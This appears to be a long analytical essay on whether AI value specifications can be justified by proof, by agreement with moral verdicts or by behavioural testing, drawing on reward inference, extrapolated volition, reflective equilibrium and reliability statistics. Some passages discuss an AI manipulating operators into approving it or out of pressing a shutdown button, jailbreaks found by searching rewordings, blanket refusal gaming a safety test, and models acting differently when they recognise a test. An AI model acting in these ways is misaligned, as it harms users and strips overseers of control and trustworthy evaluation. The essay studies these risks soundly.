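All four predict the same behaviour, so watching Sam for longer won't show which is right. Asking him won't either, because his answers are also behaviour, and a man who always does the opposite of what he wants might say the opposite too. Any reward function fits his behaviour. Sam might want only to collect stamps, as long as his planner ignores this and produces the behaviour we see. The proof of the general theorem is equally short.

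When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this preference doesn't work here. Any explanation of Sam's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The explanation in which Sam ignores his wants is that program plus a few lines, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner always gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length, so preferring simple explanations can't distinguish what Sam wants from its exact opposite.

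They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The theorems also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, the problem with opposites is serious enough on its own.

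Looking inside a person's head may help us infer what she wants, but only if we know what the parts of her brain represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker. She might want Bob's money and think her cards are better, or she might want Bob to win and think he has the stronger hand. If we could read her decision process and see that she estimated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. That would require knowing which parts of her brain stand for "cards" and "chance of winning", and those parts are not labeled.

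People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, such as that hardly anyone systematically does the opposite of what they want. They call these normative assumptions, and propose finding a minimal set and stating it openly. This seems the right response, because it allows a theorem of the usual form: if people plan in the stated way, then the inferred values are theirs.

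Researchers have tested and weakened such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that uses tasks with known goals to learn how people plan. This works for a driving game where everyone is trying not to crash, but applying the result to the rest of someone's life requires a further assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that the person behaves the same way throughout, allowing for someone who is still learning.

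Economists have a related problem even when they assume that people plan sensibly. With two situations and two actions, there are four unknown rewards, but the data provide only two independent numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each situation. Economists usually add restrictions, such as setting one action's reward to zero in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the restrictions are wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. But some predictions are the same under any choice of restrictions. An AI system could rely on those without knowing the true rewards, but only if it had already ruled out explanations like the one in which Sam does the opposite of what he wants.

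### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, rejects giving an AI a list of moral principles, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones. He would have the AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B. The AI would make the same kind of correction on much harder questions, using a detailed model of each person's mind and of how people would influence each other.

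Yudkowsky describes three ways that extrapolating people's wishes could go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results were too chaotic, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

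Yudkowsky did not define the extrapolation mathematically, so nobody can prove much about it yet. With a definition, someone could try to prove that a system carries out the extrapolation, or that it shuts down when spread exceeds a limit. Neither proof would show that the result would be good. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature, but added "I'm not sure about this part." He also pointed out that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it one, since a program given that name could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves.

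The process could also rewrite itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different one. The regress then becomes circular, because the procedure is judged by its own results. But a bad procedure can pass that test too. Yudkowsky mentions a hypothetical Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. If a procedure consulted only Dennis, its results would presumably favour keeping it. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must supply a satisfactory starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different final results.

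### Two attempts to write the procedure down

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, released in 2019, is a procedure of this kind written as computer code. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and every adult human brain in it. It then works in three stages:

1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm (a set of beliefs, wants and rules for choosing) that best matches what the brain does, preferring short and rational ones.
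2. Simulate all the ways the person could develop. Give more weight to those that are likely, that satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and that avoid changes from unrelated causes such as noise or bias.
3. Combine everyone's resulting values into one ranking of outcomes.

The preference for rational algorithms responds to Armstrong and Mindermann by ruling out the Sam who always does what he wants least. It is a normative assumption written in code. Because the code is exact, people could prove facts about it, such as that a version with suitable approximations always finishes running. Ku knew of only one part that no computer could calculate exactly, and about 42% of the procedures had automated tests.

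Readers still found questions that no such proof would answer. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, one asked how the program could tell a distortion from a genuine value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from the person's own higher standards, so the program must still identify those standards correctly. Another reader noticed that the final ranking covered only definite outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with a gamble that had a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. Ku agreed that this needed changing.

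The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), from the research group Orthogonal, relies on an actual person instead of an idealised one. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, sets it out in mathematical notation. A person receives a question file on a computer and later saves an answer. The mathematics picks out this file among all the universes that a computer could simulate, replaces its contents with another question of the same length, runs the laws of physics forward, and reads the answer the person would have given. The new question might be "return a good scoring of actions". The answer has to be a formula that scores actions, and the AI's goal is to choose an action that scores highly. The AI can't calculate all this exactly, so it has to make good guesses.

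If someone filled in the missing pieces, they could prove that this goal is well defined, and perhaps that it picks out the intended file in simple simulated worlds. But Leake and Persson assume several of those pieces, including a model of physics and a way to sign answers so that the AI could not forge them even with "superintelligently clever tricks". They describe the final scoring only as "hopefully, good". The outcome also depends heavily on the values of whoever answers. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges that if the people answering cared only about maximising diamonds, the AI would maximise diamonds.

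In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku objects to this kind of trust in one person's judgement, arguing that even the most virtuous people in history turned out to have glaring moral flaws. Ku's own method avoids that dependence but needs a correct theory of what makes a value someone's own. Neither the person's judgement nor the theory can be proved right without a further standard.

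### Can a fair process supply the target?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined as a general goal. Someone has to decide what the target should be, then find out what people want and what an action will lead to, and the target may change in the meantime. Großmann illustrates the difficulty of choosing a target with a method for removing bias from language software. Its developers had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes, and the method deleted the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

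He also argues that developers must set the target in advance, because otherwise people can describe almost any later harm as misalignment. For instance, if an AI in 2000 had invented the design behind today's language models, a disaster involving those models would not show that the AI had acted against anyone's intentions.

AI systems may also change the values that people use to judge them. Suppose the specification requires that people approve of what the system does. A system could satisfy it by persuading people to approve, and a proof that the system meets the specification would still hold. To rule this out, the specification needs a standard for which changes in people's values are legitimate.

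One reply, which Großmann attributes to Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process instead of looking for one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but objects that people then have to define a fair process. He is right, although the approach may still be progress, since people who disagree about a verdict often accept the court that reached it. They do so because of experience and argument, however, and a proof that an AI follows the process would not show that the process is fair.

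His broader claim that alignment can't be solved relies partly on worst-case results like the undecidability of the halting problem. He accepts that these results don't rule out success with narrow, precise targets under restricted conditions.

### Narrower targets

Many researchers now aim for less than a full account of what is good. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith focuses on avoiding the bad forms of AI takeover while still getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI. This makes the target much easier to choose. Total utilitarians and their critics disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion, but nearly all agree that an AI should not kill everyone. Developers can rely on that agreement without resolving the other disagreements.

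People agree less about borderline cases, and a formal specification has to define exactly where the boundary is. A specification that forbids any action followed by a million deaths might forbid every action in a severe famine, including sending food. Forbidding actions that *cause* a million deaths is better, but then someone has to define what would have happened otherwise and how much of the blame falls on the AI. Großmann adds that a rule against catastrophes assumes people can identify them in advance, but in a complex society small changes can have very large effects.

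Another narrow target is an AI that people can always correct or switch off. Engineers could specify part of this without a moral theory. For example, they could prove, given a model of the hardware, that pressing a button cuts the power within a second. But an AI that talked its operators out of pressing the button would also satisfy that specification, so developers would want to forbid manipulation too.

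Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. This definition could separate an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but only for someone who already knows the person's reward function, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. The definition has no neutral baseline, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their preferences. They also point out that an AI serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible might take control away from that person.

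A designer could use a cruder rule instead, such as allowing the AI to send its operators only status codes from a fixed list. People could read the whole list and agree that nothing on it was manipulative, and a proof could then cover every message the AI might send. But the AI could no longer explain a problem to its operators or advise them what to do about it.

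## How far does agreement with known ethical conclusions support a value specification?

People can't prove a value specification right, but they can check whether what it requires in particular cases matches moral verdicts they are already sure of, such as that slavery is wrong. Suppose a specification tells an AI system to maximise people's total income. A factory could earn $10 million by poisoning a river, and the villagers who died downstream would have earned only $1 million. Following the specification would mean poisoning the river, which is clearly wrong, so the specification fails. Each case that a specification gets right gives it some support.

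Checking a value specification against known ethical conclusions is similar to testing a scientific theory by comparing its predictions with observations. In ethics, though, the observations are people's opinions, and people have often been confidently wrong. The check also requires working out what the specification implies, which nobody can yet do for a procedure like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

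### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a more elaborate version of this method. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept by their fit with each other. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less attached to. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

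Rawls starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that explain these judgements, and revise either until the two fit. Someone might believe both that lying is always wrong and that she should lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and most people would add an exception to the principle. In another case she might keep the principle and change her judgement. So a specification that disagrees with a known conclusion isn't necessarily wrong, although it takes a very good argument to overturn a conclusion as secure as the wrongness of slavery.

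In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her existing judgements with only minor changes. Rawls favoured the wide version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from fields like psychology and economics. She may revise any of her judgements as she does so. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process.

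Norman Daniels added that a theory supports a moral conclusion only if there are independent reasons to believe the theory. For example, someone might defend the view that nobody should be very badly off by arguing that people are never responsible for their choices. If she believes this theory only because it leads to her view, it adds no support. Daniels wanted to rule out principles that fit the known verdicts by accident, as "every coin in this purse is copper" might fit ten coins without being a law of nature. Michael DePaul thought that considering enough cases would expose such accidents even without this condition.

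Some critics complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to count as a method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer them in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a formal model that includes a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. But even an exact procedure starts from whatever commitments the person supplies.

### Are the starting judgements any good?

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that evolution, rather than moral insight, explains many considered judgements. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Far fewer would push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person to save five. Singer thinks only the footbridge case sets off a strong emotional response because our ancestors could long kill each other by hand, while killing with a trolley has been possible only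 for the last century or two. He considers that difference morally irrelevant. If he is right, a specification that approves of pushing the man should not be judged worse for it.

Defenders reply that someone who finds Singer convincing can drop the footbridge judgement and keep using the method. Singer calls a method that can absorb every objection this way "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as privileged or inadmissible in advance. That answer is less useful to an engineer who needs a fixed list of test cases than it may be to a philosopher, because anyone with a good argument can challenge what is on the list.

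Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different problem in 2010. A calm, well-informed person might be confident that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgement, and principles that fit it could be coherent. One remedy is to admit only judgements that are already justified, but defenders of reflective equilibrium object that the method is supposed to work out which judgements those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this person to a scientist who is determined to deny climate change and gets unreasonable results while apparently following scientific procedure. This is a fair defence of the method, but it implies that fitting a set of judgements supports a specification only if the judgements are reasonably good.

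Rawls's requirement that people have nothing to gain can also cause problems, since it might exclude a Black person's judgement that racial discrimination is wrong. T. R. Edward suggests starting instead from judgements in which the person has less of a stake, such as that a university should not fire someone for a tattoo unrelated to his job. General principles that explain this judgement would also forbid racial discrimination, but only if people accepted principles that general.

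Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases changed professional philosophers' verdicts, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. A list of known conclusions should therefore favour verdicts that stay the same however someone describes the case.

### Two rules that agree on familiar cases

Even if every known conclusion is correct, two specifications can agree with all of them and still disagree about other cases. This is called underdetermination, and population ethics has a simple example.

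One rule ranks outcomes by total welfare, and another ranks them by average welfare. The average is the total divided by the number of people, n. If n is the same in both outcomes, dividing by it can't change which outcome comes out ahead. So the rules always agree about how to divide an inheritance among three children, or which of two patients a doctor should treat first. They can disagree when the number of people varies:

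| Outcome | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at welfare 8 | 80 | 8 |
| 100 people at welfare 2 | 200 | 2 |

The total rule ranks the hundred people above the ten, and the average rule does the reverse. The two rules agree whenever the population is fixed, so even a million such cases would not show which rule is right. DePaul's advice to consider more cases therefore helps only if some of them are of a new kind.

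Many other rules fit the same cases. For any fixed amount c, a rule can subtract c from each person's welfare before adding up, which gives the total minus nc for n people. When the population is fixed, all these rules rank outcomes exactly as the total does, so such cases can't be used to choose between them. When the population varies, the rankings can differ. In the example above, the rule compares 80 − 10c with 200 − 100c, so it prefers the ten people whenever c is more than 4/3.

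The rules do disagree in a few cases where people are confident of the answer. In one such case, the only person alive has a life of terrible suffering, at welfare −100, and someone could create a second person at −90. This would raise the average from −100 to −95, so it is an improvement under the average rule. It would also lower the total from −100 to −190, so it is worse under the total rule. Nearly everyone is sure that creating the second life makes things worse, which is strong evidence against the average rule.

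The total rule also faces an objection, because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which many people are about equally sure is false. Arrhenius's theorems show that no ranking of populations can agree with everything people find obvious about them.

### What a hundred agreements can establish

We can use probability theory to estimate roughly how strongly agreement supports a specification. Suppose we start with the probabilities in the first column of the table below. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Assume that the tests are independent, and that a specification that is wrong about some familiar cases has a 90% chance of passing each one, while the other kinds always pass. The specification we are testing passes them all.

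| The specification is... | Before testing | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 5% | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| Right only on familiar cases | 35% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Wrong on some familiar cases | 60% | 34.3% | 0.004% |

After n passes, the probability that the specification is right everywhere is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, the last term in the denominator approaches zero and the probability rises toward 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, but never exceeds it. A specification that is right everywhere and one that is right only on familiar cases both pass every familiar test, so further passes leave the odds between them at 1 to 7.

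The hundred passes still raise the probability that the specification is right on familiar cases from 40% to more than 99.99%, which may be enough for a system that will only meet such cases. For a system that will meet other cases, the specification must also be right there, and the probability that it is right everywhere depends mostly on the starting probabilities. Someone who initially thought "right everywhere" and "right only on familiar cases" were equally likely would end up at 50% instead of 12.5% on the same evidence.

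Real tests are also less independent than these. Slavery, serfdom and forced marriage are wrong for overlapping reasons, so a specification that gets one right will probably get the others right. If a hundred cases provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the specification still has a 34% chance of being wrong on some familiar cases.

### Which agreements count for more

Cases on which the rival specifications disagree are much stronger evidence than cases on which they agree. Suppose a specification that is right only on familiar cases has a 50% chance of getting each unfamiliar case right. Once the specification being tested has passed the hundred familiar cases, passing one unfamiliar case raises the probability that it is right everywhere from 12.5% to 22%, and passing three raises it to 53%.

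But this assumes that people know the right answers to the unfamiliar cases. If their verdicts are right only 80% of the time, three agreements raise the probability to 37%, and if their verdicts are no better than coin flips, agreement provides no evidence. *reflective equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology, goes further and argues that people aren't justified in starting from immediate judgements about unfamiliar situations. That seems too strong, since few people doubt their judgement about the two suffering lives, but cases that are both unfamiliar and this clear are rare.

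Agreement with a known conclusion is also weaker evidence if the writer used that case to develop the specification. If someone keeps patching a specification until it passes all hundred tests, it will pass whether or not the rest of it is any good, so the probabilities stay at 5%, 35% and 60%. Software developers avoid this by hiding some tests from the programmer. This is harder in ethics because nobody who writes a value specification can forget that slavery is wrong, so the hidden cases have to be ones the writer has never thought about.

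Simplicity helps rule out specifications that nobody would take seriously. "Maximise welfare until 2040 and minimise it afterwards" agrees with every verdict anyone has reached so far. Goodman made the same point about science, using invented colour words that change their meaning at a certain date. People dismiss such rules because they are needlessly complicated, which means giving them a very low starting probability in the calculation above. But the total and average rules are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't even be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The truth about ethics, if there is one, might also be complicated.

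Checking a specification's reasons as well as its verdict can make a familiar case more informative. Suppose a specification condemns slavery because enslaved people produce less than free workers. Its verdict is right for now, but it would approve of slavery if slavery became efficient. If a specification that is right only on familiar cases has a 50% chance of giving the right reason, then one correct reason is as much evidence as one correct verdict on an unfamiliar case. But people agree much less about reasons than about verdicts. A utilitarian condemns slavery because it causes suffering, while a Kantian condemns it because it treats people as tools, so a specification that gives one of these reasons will look wrong to some people.

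### When the known conclusions are wrong

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of some enormous wrong that it doesn't recognise, as nearly every past society was. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

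He also argues that we could go wrong in many ways. We might be wrong about animals, prisons, abortion, or how much we owe to the very poor. If we are 95% confident that we have avoided catastrophe on each of 15 independent questions, the chance that we have avoided it on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

The 46% figure assumes that the 15 possible mistakes are independent, but some exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. The chance of having avoided all 15 would be only 25% if they were all mutually exclusive, and 95% if making one meant making all of them. Williams considers 46% generous, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some of the risks are higher than 5%.

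The same arithmetic applies to testing a specification. If people used those 15 beliefs as known conclusions, a perfectly correct specification would probably disagree with at least one of them, so anyone who required complete agreement would probably reject it.

If the list contains errors, a perfect record may give little or no support to the claim that a specification is right everywhere, and can even count against it. Suppose each of the hundred accepted verdicts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and replace the hypothesis "right only on familiar cases" with "reproduces accepted opinion, mistakes included". A specification that is right everywhere has only a 37% chance of matching all hundred verdicts, while one that copies opinion is certain to match them. After a hundred agreements, the probability of "right everywhere" is about 5%, the same as before the test. If each verdict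 has a 5% chance of being wrong, that probability falls below 0.1%.

People can reduce this problem by using only the verdicts they are surest of. For example, we should be much more than 95% confident that slavery is wrong. But a list of only such verdicts leaves out most of the cases on which serious rival specifications disagree.

Williams recommends treating moral progress as urgent and keeping enough spare resources and flexibility to change course quickly once someone finds the mistake. A value specification that nobody could revise would prevent that change of course.

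### Would the opinions of 1800 have ruled out slavery?

How far agreement with known ethical conclusions supports a value specification depends partly on whose conclusions they are. By 1800 several northern American states had begun to abolish slavery, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti had won their freedom in a revolution, but slavery was still legal in the American South and the British colonies. A plantation owner's list of known conclusions might have included the right to own slaves, which the people he enslaved would have left out of theirs.

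An optimistic answer is that even slave owners held beliefs that counted against slavery. They believed in the Golden Rule, and none of them wanted to be slaves. A thorough enough search for reflective equilibrium might have overturned their support for slavery on the basis of these beliefs.

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, studied the American abolitionist movement and found that arguments like the Golden Rule mostly failed. She argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white people on both sides shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. She also argues that social power biases the judgements people start from. Her evidence comes from one country and from people with a stake in slavery, and a more impartial reasoner might have done better with the same premises. Many of the racist premises were claims of fact,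 which better evidence could have corrected. Still, seeking only coherence among the beliefs of the time would have given people no particular reason to give up those premises rather than the ones that conflicted with them.

Following the trend in moral opinion, instead of the opinions of a single year, could still lead to wrong conclusions. In a dialogue in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character argues that Europeans had been colonising more and more of the world since about 1450, so someone extrapolating the trend in 1750 would have concluded in favour of colonialism.

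Researchers can now study past opinion using language models trained only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918, which reproduce the prejudices of the period. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single sample from a prompt that named the topic, so it shows that the model can be prompted to express the prejudice but gives little evidence of how often it does so.

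Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026, *Time Machine Experiments*) used a larger model called Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned only from English text published before 1930. Their 240 participants talked to either Talkie or a current model and predicted whether it would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those assigned to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people at the time believed.

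Researchers could run a rough version of the slavery experiment with a similar model trained on text from before 1800. They would treat the model's most confident verdicts as known conclusions, adjust principles and verdicts until they fit, and check whether the resulting principles condemned slavery. But enslaved people wrote very few of the books and newspapers the model would have learned from.

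### Tests of language models

A current language model has no formal value specification from which to derive verdicts, so researchers give the model the cases and compare its answers with people's. Results on simple agreement are mixed. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agree more closely with these decisions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity,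 than the Americans did.

The studies used different cases and different people, so their results don't contradict each other. But a trend on one set of cases is a poor guide to the trend on another. Agreement with the public is also not the same as agreement with known ethical conclusions. The Moral Machine measures, among other things, how much people's choices depend on social status, so a model would score better if it copied a preference for saving rich people.

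Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) directly compared familiar cases with new ones in *Discerning What Matters*. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 moral scenarios from published research. The questions covered which features mattered, how much, why, what to conclude, and what else one would need to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without seeing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any question, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, equivalent to beating the human answer about 58% of the time.

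For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models were now significantly worse than the humans at identifying the relevant features. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and they also contained few irrelevant details because most had already been removed, so the study can't show how much each factor contributed to the reversal. The models are also old by now. But the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a high score on published cases will carry over to new ones.

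*MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning about moral dilemmas rather than their verdicts. Its 1,000 dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A team of 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and another AI model judges whether an answer meets it. The researchers keep half the dilemmas private so that models can't learn them. They found that neither a model's size nor its scores in maths and coding predicted how well it did.

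As a check, experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. The test therefore measures reasoning separately from the verdict, so a model can score well while recommending the wrong action.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think such results make models look worse than they are. They had models write their own lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, instead of grading the models' essays against the philosophers' criteria. On 100 of the dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for their essays. Points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

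This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter in dilemmas of this kind, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. A small model with 8 billion parameters covered 86% of the philosophers' points, a higher share than one of the leading models did, although its essays scored only 54%. A model can therefore probably achieve high coverage by listing every standard consideration. Such a list is useful in an unfamiliar case, but someone still has to decide which considerations outweigh the others.

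Models' verdicts can also change when the morally relevant facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small changes in wording had little effect on whom models blamed in everyday conflicts. Telling the story from another person's point of view, or asking for the verdict before the explanation instead of after it, had a larger effect. Most of the changed verdicts were in borderline cases. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted verdicts by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model could therefore agree with nearly every known ethical conclusion and still be unreliable in slightly different cases.

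Stated reasons don't always help either. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) classified more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas and found that some models regularly gave a justification that did not match the action they chose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains a related worry, which Julia Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. In a *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues argue that developers should test for moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for the right reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they consider this competence likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

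Training can make models apply a moral theory more consistently to new cases. *MoralReason* (2025) describes models trained to reason according to a particular theory, using a dataset built from 680 ambiguous scenarios. On scenarios they had not seen, their alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. These gains are encouraging for anyone who has already chosen a theory, but they don't show which theory is right, because a model trained as a utilitarian and one trained as a deontologist could both score well on the same new case while recommending opposite actions.

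## What can tests of behaviour show about situations that were not tested?

Even if everyone agreed on the moral theory a model should follow, its developer would still have to show that the model follows it. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model, so developers mostly test how it behaves. Engineers have known for decades how much they can infer about a system's future behaviour from tests without failures, but their results rely on assumptions that are reasonable for many machines and often false for AI.

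### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and it gets through n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large enough to make this chance less than 5%, the clean record would be surprising, so we can rule out those values of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that we can't rule out satisfies

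(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on tests of that kind.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of trials. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 540,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the testing time from 340,000 years to 34, but only if the test conditions matched real flights.

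Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and showing that two particular programs don't would take about as much testing as establishing the low failure rate directly.

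Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered someone who has watched a system run for t hours without a failure and knows nothing else about it. If the system fails at a constant rate λ, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Treat every value of λ as equally plausible at the start. Then the chance of surviving another s hours is

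t / (t + s).

When the future period is as long as the test period (s = t), the probability of no failure is 1/2, so a thousand hours without a failure support only even odds of another thousand. Being 99% sure of the next thousand hours would require 99,000 hours without a failure first.

More confidence than this requires other evidence about the system. Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results without requiring a complete set of starting probabilities. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), start from the probability that a program has no faults. An engineer might put this at 90%, perhaps because of a proof, and leave 10% for mistakes in the specification or the assumptions. For that 10%, the method assumes the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. After t hours without a failure, the chance of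 another t without one is then at least 97% instead of 50%, and the chance of another 10t is at least 92% instead of 9%. The chances stay this high because a high failure rate would probably have been exposed in the first t hours, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure in the next t.

This is a good example of proof and testing supporting each other. But it depends on the 90%, and nobody could justify a figure like that for a current language model, because users keep finding inputs that make these models misbehave.

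### Why AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, but a model's users will ask it things that no tester thought of.

Some users also search for failures. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse. A tester who tries 3,000 random rewordings has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and can then post it online for others to use. The failure rate in use therefore depends on how hard people search for failures, which the tester can't control.

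A model that passes 3 million representative tests might still fail once in a million conversations, which would mean 100 failures a day if it has 100 million conversations a day. The failures may also happen all at once, because every copy of the model has the same parameters and a message that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Another AI model usually does the grading, and if it detects only a fraction s of the failures, the bound of 3/n becomes 3/(sn). A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound. Anthropic's November 2026 advice on building safety tests recommended checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

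A model that refuses every conversation about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, while failing people who needed help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. It also recommends testing models in long conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may produce harmful information by the fifth. A model's score can even depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

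Better tests of this kind would fix many of these problems, but they would not be enough for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure in which the testers can observe only a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis θ describes how the model would behave in every possible interaction, including ones outside the tests. The model may also receive a signal z that is correlated with testing, such as a standard phrase in its instructions. Its behaviour is then a policy

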